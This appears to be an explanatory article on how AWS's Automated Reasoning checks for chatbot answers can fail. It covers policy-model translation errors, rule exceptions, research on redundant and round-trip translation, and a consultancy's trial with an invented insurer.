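A correct verdict doesn't show that the translation was correct. Suppose an employee has worked for 18 years, but the translation is `tenureMonths = 18` instead of 216. The leave rule requires more than 12 months, so the verdict is VALID either way. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "verdict-preserving unfaithfulness" for a translation that produces the expected verdict but has the wrong meaning. The mistake stays hidden until a question comes up for which 18 months and 18 years lead to different answers.

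### Wrong or missing rules

The most dangerous mistake in a policy model is a lost condition. In an example from AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy*, a company grants parental leave to full-time employees after 12 months, but the policy model contains this rule:

`(=> isFullTime eligibleForParentalLeave)`

If the chatbot tells a full-time employee of three months that she qualifies, the verdict is VALID and the proof is correct. Losing a whole rule usually does less harm, because the solver can no longer prove answers that depended on it. Those answers become SATISFIABLE, and the company doesn't approve them.

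Repairs can introduce new errors. AWS suggests, as one fix, adding a rule that full-time employees with 12 months or less of service are not eligible. If the first rule stays unchanged, the two rules contradict each other for the employee with three months of service, and the verdict becomes IMPOSSIBLE. The same guide uses a very similar pair of rules as an example of a conflict. To get the verdict INVALID for the wrong answer, the company also has to add the missing condition to the first rule.

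An and colleagues list tables of numbers, cross-references, unstated assumptions, ambiguous pronouns and unstated time limits as sources of translation error. For long or wordy documents, AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* recommends first having a language model rewrite the text as if-then rules. It warns that the model may invent rules, misread conditions or drop exceptions, so a person has to compare the rewritten text with the original.

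### Ambiguous source documents

Sometimes the document can be read in more than one way. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) discusses a requirement that all requests to a payment service "must be authenticated". In the example, a language model translates this into four different formulas, all reasonable readings of the sentence. The loosest accepts any valid credential, while one of the strictest requires both sides to present certificates and the request to carry a signed token.

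An and colleagues found similar problems in Ryanair's refund policy. A passenger may be entitled to a refund if the flight leaves at least five hours late, but it is unclear whether this applies to someone who took the flight. The policy is also unclear about what happens if a death occurs on the day of travel rather than before it.

Only the airline can settle such questions. If nobody asks it, the solver applies whichever reading the language model produced. Redundant translation doesn't prevent this, because the system uses it only for answers, not for the source document. AWS also has a tool that automatically rewrites variable descriptions to make translations more consistent. Someone at the airline has to review the changes, since a clearer description could lead all the models to produce the same unintended reading.

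### Misread answers and missing variables

The effect of a misread answer depends on the rule. If "2 years" becomes `tenureMonths = 2`, the verdict for an employee who qualifies for parental leave is SATISFIABLE, and the company defers its answer. But if another rule puts everyone with less than six months' service on probation, a chatbot could wrongly tell the same employee that she is on probation, and the verdict would be VALID. Percentages carry a similar risk, because a model may translate "5%" as either 5 or 0.05.

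A policy model may also have no variable for an important fact. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy model has a variable for having a doctor's note but none for whether the note is genuine, the verdict may be VALID, because the translation omits "fake" and the solver proves only that a student with a note can submit late.

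According to AWS, the system will probably list "fake doctor's note" among the parts of the text it couldn't translate. This helps only if the company's software reads that list. Software that looks only at the worst verdict could easily miss it, because the severity ranking in AWS's guide runs from TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS to VALID and doesn't include NO_TRANSLATIONS, the result that marks untranslated text.

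AWS documents several other limits:

- The checks support only US English.
- They ignore text unrelated to the rules, so they can't tell a company that an answer is off-topic.
- They don't detect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the model in the text.
- If part of a message is in an encoded form such as Base64, the checks may not evaluate any of it.
- They need the complete answer, so they don't work with interfaces that send text to the user as the model writes it.

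### The airline refund study

An and colleagues measured how much vetting helps by comparing two policy models of the Ryanair policy, one straight from the automatic translation and one that people had revised. The tests came in equal parts from sentences copied from the policy, questions and answers written by a language model, and questions and answers written by three people. The researchers decided the correct verdicts by hand. Of the 62 tests, 44 had correct answers and 18 had bad ones.

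| Policy model | Correct answers marked VALID | Bad answers marked VALID | Soundness | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not vetted | 11 of 44 | 2 of 18 | 96.8% | 84.6% | 25.0% |
| Vetted | 20 of 44 | 0 of 18 | 100% | 100% | 45.5% |

An and colleagues print a false-positive rate of 8.7% for the unvetted model, but their own counts give 2 of 18, or 11.1%.

Without vetting, soundness was below AWS's 99% target. Vetting eliminated the two false positives and nearly doubled recall, but the checks still did not return VALID for more than half of the correct answers. Vetting this one policy took several person-hours, and large documents would take much longer. AWS advises companies to start with one section, saying that ten well-tested rules are more useful than 100 untested ones.

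The study is too small to establish a low error rate. With no errors among 18 bad answers, the true error rate could be as high as about 15% (the 95% upper bound). An and colleagues also ran some of the tests while revising the model, and held out only about a third. They don't report the held-out results separately, but if six of the 18 bad answers were in that third, the upper bound based on the held-out tests alone would be about 39%.

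### When a rule meets its exception

One error came up repeatedly in the Ryanair study. The policy begins with a general rule that passengers who don't travel on a flight that operated get no refund. A later section lists exceptions, including passengers whom the airline refused to let board. The automatic translation produced both rules but didn't connect them:

`(=> (and didFlightOperate (not didPassengerTravel)) (not isRefundEligible))`

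`(=> (= flightDisruptionReason DENIED_BOARDING) isRefundEligible)`

A passenger asks about a refund after being denied boarding, and the chatbot correctly says that she is eligible. The premises are that the flight operated and that she didn't travel because she was denied boarding. The first rule makes her ineligible, and the second makes her eligible. No values can satisfy both rules, so the verdict is IMPOSSIBLE, and the system returns the two rules as the explanation.

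A human reader knows that the exception overrides the general rule. In the checks' logic, however, all rules apply at once and none takes priority, as AWS explains. The company therefore has to write the exception into the general rule:

`(=> (and didFlightOperate (not didPassengerTravel) (not (= flightDisruptionReason DENIED_BOARDING))) (not isRefundEligible))`

The chatbot's answer is now VALID. Every other exception needs the same treatment.

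The contradiction made this mistake easy to find. If the system had missed the exception entirely, nothing would have conflicted with the general rule. The checks would then have marked the chatbot's answer VALID even if it wrongly told the passenger that she was owed nothing.

### What the safeguards can miss

Redundant translation misses mistakes that all three models share, such as those caused by a vague variable description. Singh and colleagues, five of whom work at AWS, tested how well agreement identifies wrong translations, using 950 translations of 197 problems. Of these, 260 gave the expected verdict but were not logically equivalent to a reference formula. They scored each method by the probability that it would rank a random correct translation above a random wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. Agreement among five samples scored 0.863, so it is useful but far from a guarantee.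 The solver's verdict scored exactly 0.5 because every wrong translation in the test had the expected verdict.

Acar and Goldweber, also at AWS, compared ways of choosing among competing translations of 20 statements about cloud security, with experts judging the results. Choosing the most common translation gave an unsafe formula in five cases, meaning one that allowed something the original statement ruled out. Automated Reasoning checks may have a lower error rate because, by default, they require all three translations to agree.

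Their own method arranges the candidate formulas from strict to loose. At each step, a language model judges whether the extra cases allowed by the looser formula still satisfy the original statement. The method made no unsafe choices on the 20 statements, but the authors confirmed three unsafe choices on a further 152. They inspected only the cases a model judge flagged, so there may have been more.

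Companies can also test their rules with generated scenarios, which AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy* recommends as the first step. If a scenario shows a full-time employee of three months as eligible for leave, a reviewer would know that a condition is missing. These tests skip the translation of answers, so they can't detect errors in it. They also use only the variables already in the policy model, so they can't reveal that it lacks one for whether a doctor's note is genuine. Finally, they can't show situations that the rules wrongly exclude, such as a customer who is both a veteran and a teacher when the policy model treats the two as mutually exclusive.

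Question-and-answer tests cover the whole process, from ordinary language to verdict. A test with "2 years" would probably expose the missing conversion to months, because the correct answer wouldn't get the expected VALID. But a test with "18 years" would pass despite the same mistake, and the reviewer would notice it only by also looking at the translation. The tests can also miss mistakes that would only show up in questions nobody thought to ask.

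Using the fidelity report described in AWS's 2026 documentation, an expert who compares each rule with its source sentences could find a lost condition or a missing exception. A high overall score is weaker evidence of a correct translation, because a policy model could represent nearly all of a long document and still omit an important exception. AWS describes the coverage and accuracy scores in words but doesn't give a formula for either. The fidelity report compares the rules only with the source document, so it doesn't measure how well the system will translate a chatbot's answers.

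### Translating the rules back again

Another safeguard is to translate a formula back into English and then into logic again. If the two formulas are equivalent, the first translation is more likely to be faithful. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tested this on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, with an SMT solver to compare the formulas.

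At first, the two formulas were equivalent for 45% to 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law. The researchers then had a model find the step that went wrong and redo it, up to three times. This raised the share to between 79% and 86% when the same model did all the work, and to 91% and 95% when Claude diagnosed GPT's mistakes.

Rules that passed the solver's test tended to be translated better, but passing did not guarantee a correct translation. The researchers used a small language model to compare each original rule with its back-translation. The model classified the two texts as unrelated or contradictory for about 16% of the rules that passed and about 29% of those that failed. These figures probably overstate the errors, because the small model is unreliable on legal text. One author also examined 25 formulas without knowing the solver's results and found no serious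 errors. There were minor errors in one of the 14 formulas that had passed and three of the 11 that had failed.

The round-trip method misses the kind of mistake that produces a wrong VALID. If the first translation drops a condition, the English version made from it and the second formula will also lack that condition, so the two formulas will agree even though both are wrong. In the test by Singh and colleagues, a round trip scored only 0.578 at telling correct translations from wrong ones, on a different set of 488 translations.

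Attempts to repair some of the rules all failed. Amrollahi and colleagues found four common causes: missing vocabulary, complicated combinations of "and" and "or", exceptions, and numerical limits that depend on another fact. Company policies on refunds, loans and benefits contain all of these. The test was easier than AWS's task in one respect, because the researchers had prepared the vocabulary for each area of law in advance and corrected it by hand.

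A model trained to judge translations may work better. Singh and colleagues built one that takes the original problem and the formula and estimates whether they match. It scored 0.961 on their 950 translations, and 0.955 after they removed problems whose text also appeared in its training data. Such a model could catch errors that agreement misses. But it would rely on a second opinion from a language model, which AWS designed the checks to avoid, although only on the narrower question of whether a formula matches a text.

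### A trial outside AWS

The consultancy tecRacer tried the checks in September 2025, a month after their general release. The firm publishes tutorials on AWS products and sells AI development and consulting, so it has a commercial interest in their use. tecRacer's *The cure?* describes an invented company that insures customers against zombies, vampires and aliens. The author uploaded the company's rules, tested the resulting policy model, and ran the same set of questions twice.

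One rule limits coverage to 50 zombies per incident. When the chatbot said that 51 zombies were not covered, the first run returned VALID and cited two rules that correctly supported the verdict. The second run returned TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS. tecRacer attributes the difference to the randomness of language models. That is plausible, but the inputs may also have differed, because the printed question has "hold" in the first run and "held" in the second. Two other answers received the same verdict in both runs.

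The insurer doesn't allow vampires and zombies in the same coverage area, and it covers at most four vampires per household. In a later test, the chatbot said that a basic policy covered a customer with five vampires and ten zombies living together. This appears to break both rules, yet the verdict was SATISFIABLE, not INVALID. tecRacer doesn't explain why, but one of the extracted rules may explain it. The rule makes `isCohabitationAllowed` false when both creatures are present, but that doesn't affect whether the policy covers them unless another rule connects cohabitation to coverage.

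The checks withheld VALID both times, so neither result was a wrong approval. This fits AWS's benchmark, where the checks failed to approve many correct answers but approved few bad ones. tecRacer didn't try to measure an error rate, and a handful of questions about one invented insurer couldn't establish one. A search of research preprints found no independent test of the checks' accuracy, although one may have appeared elsewhere.
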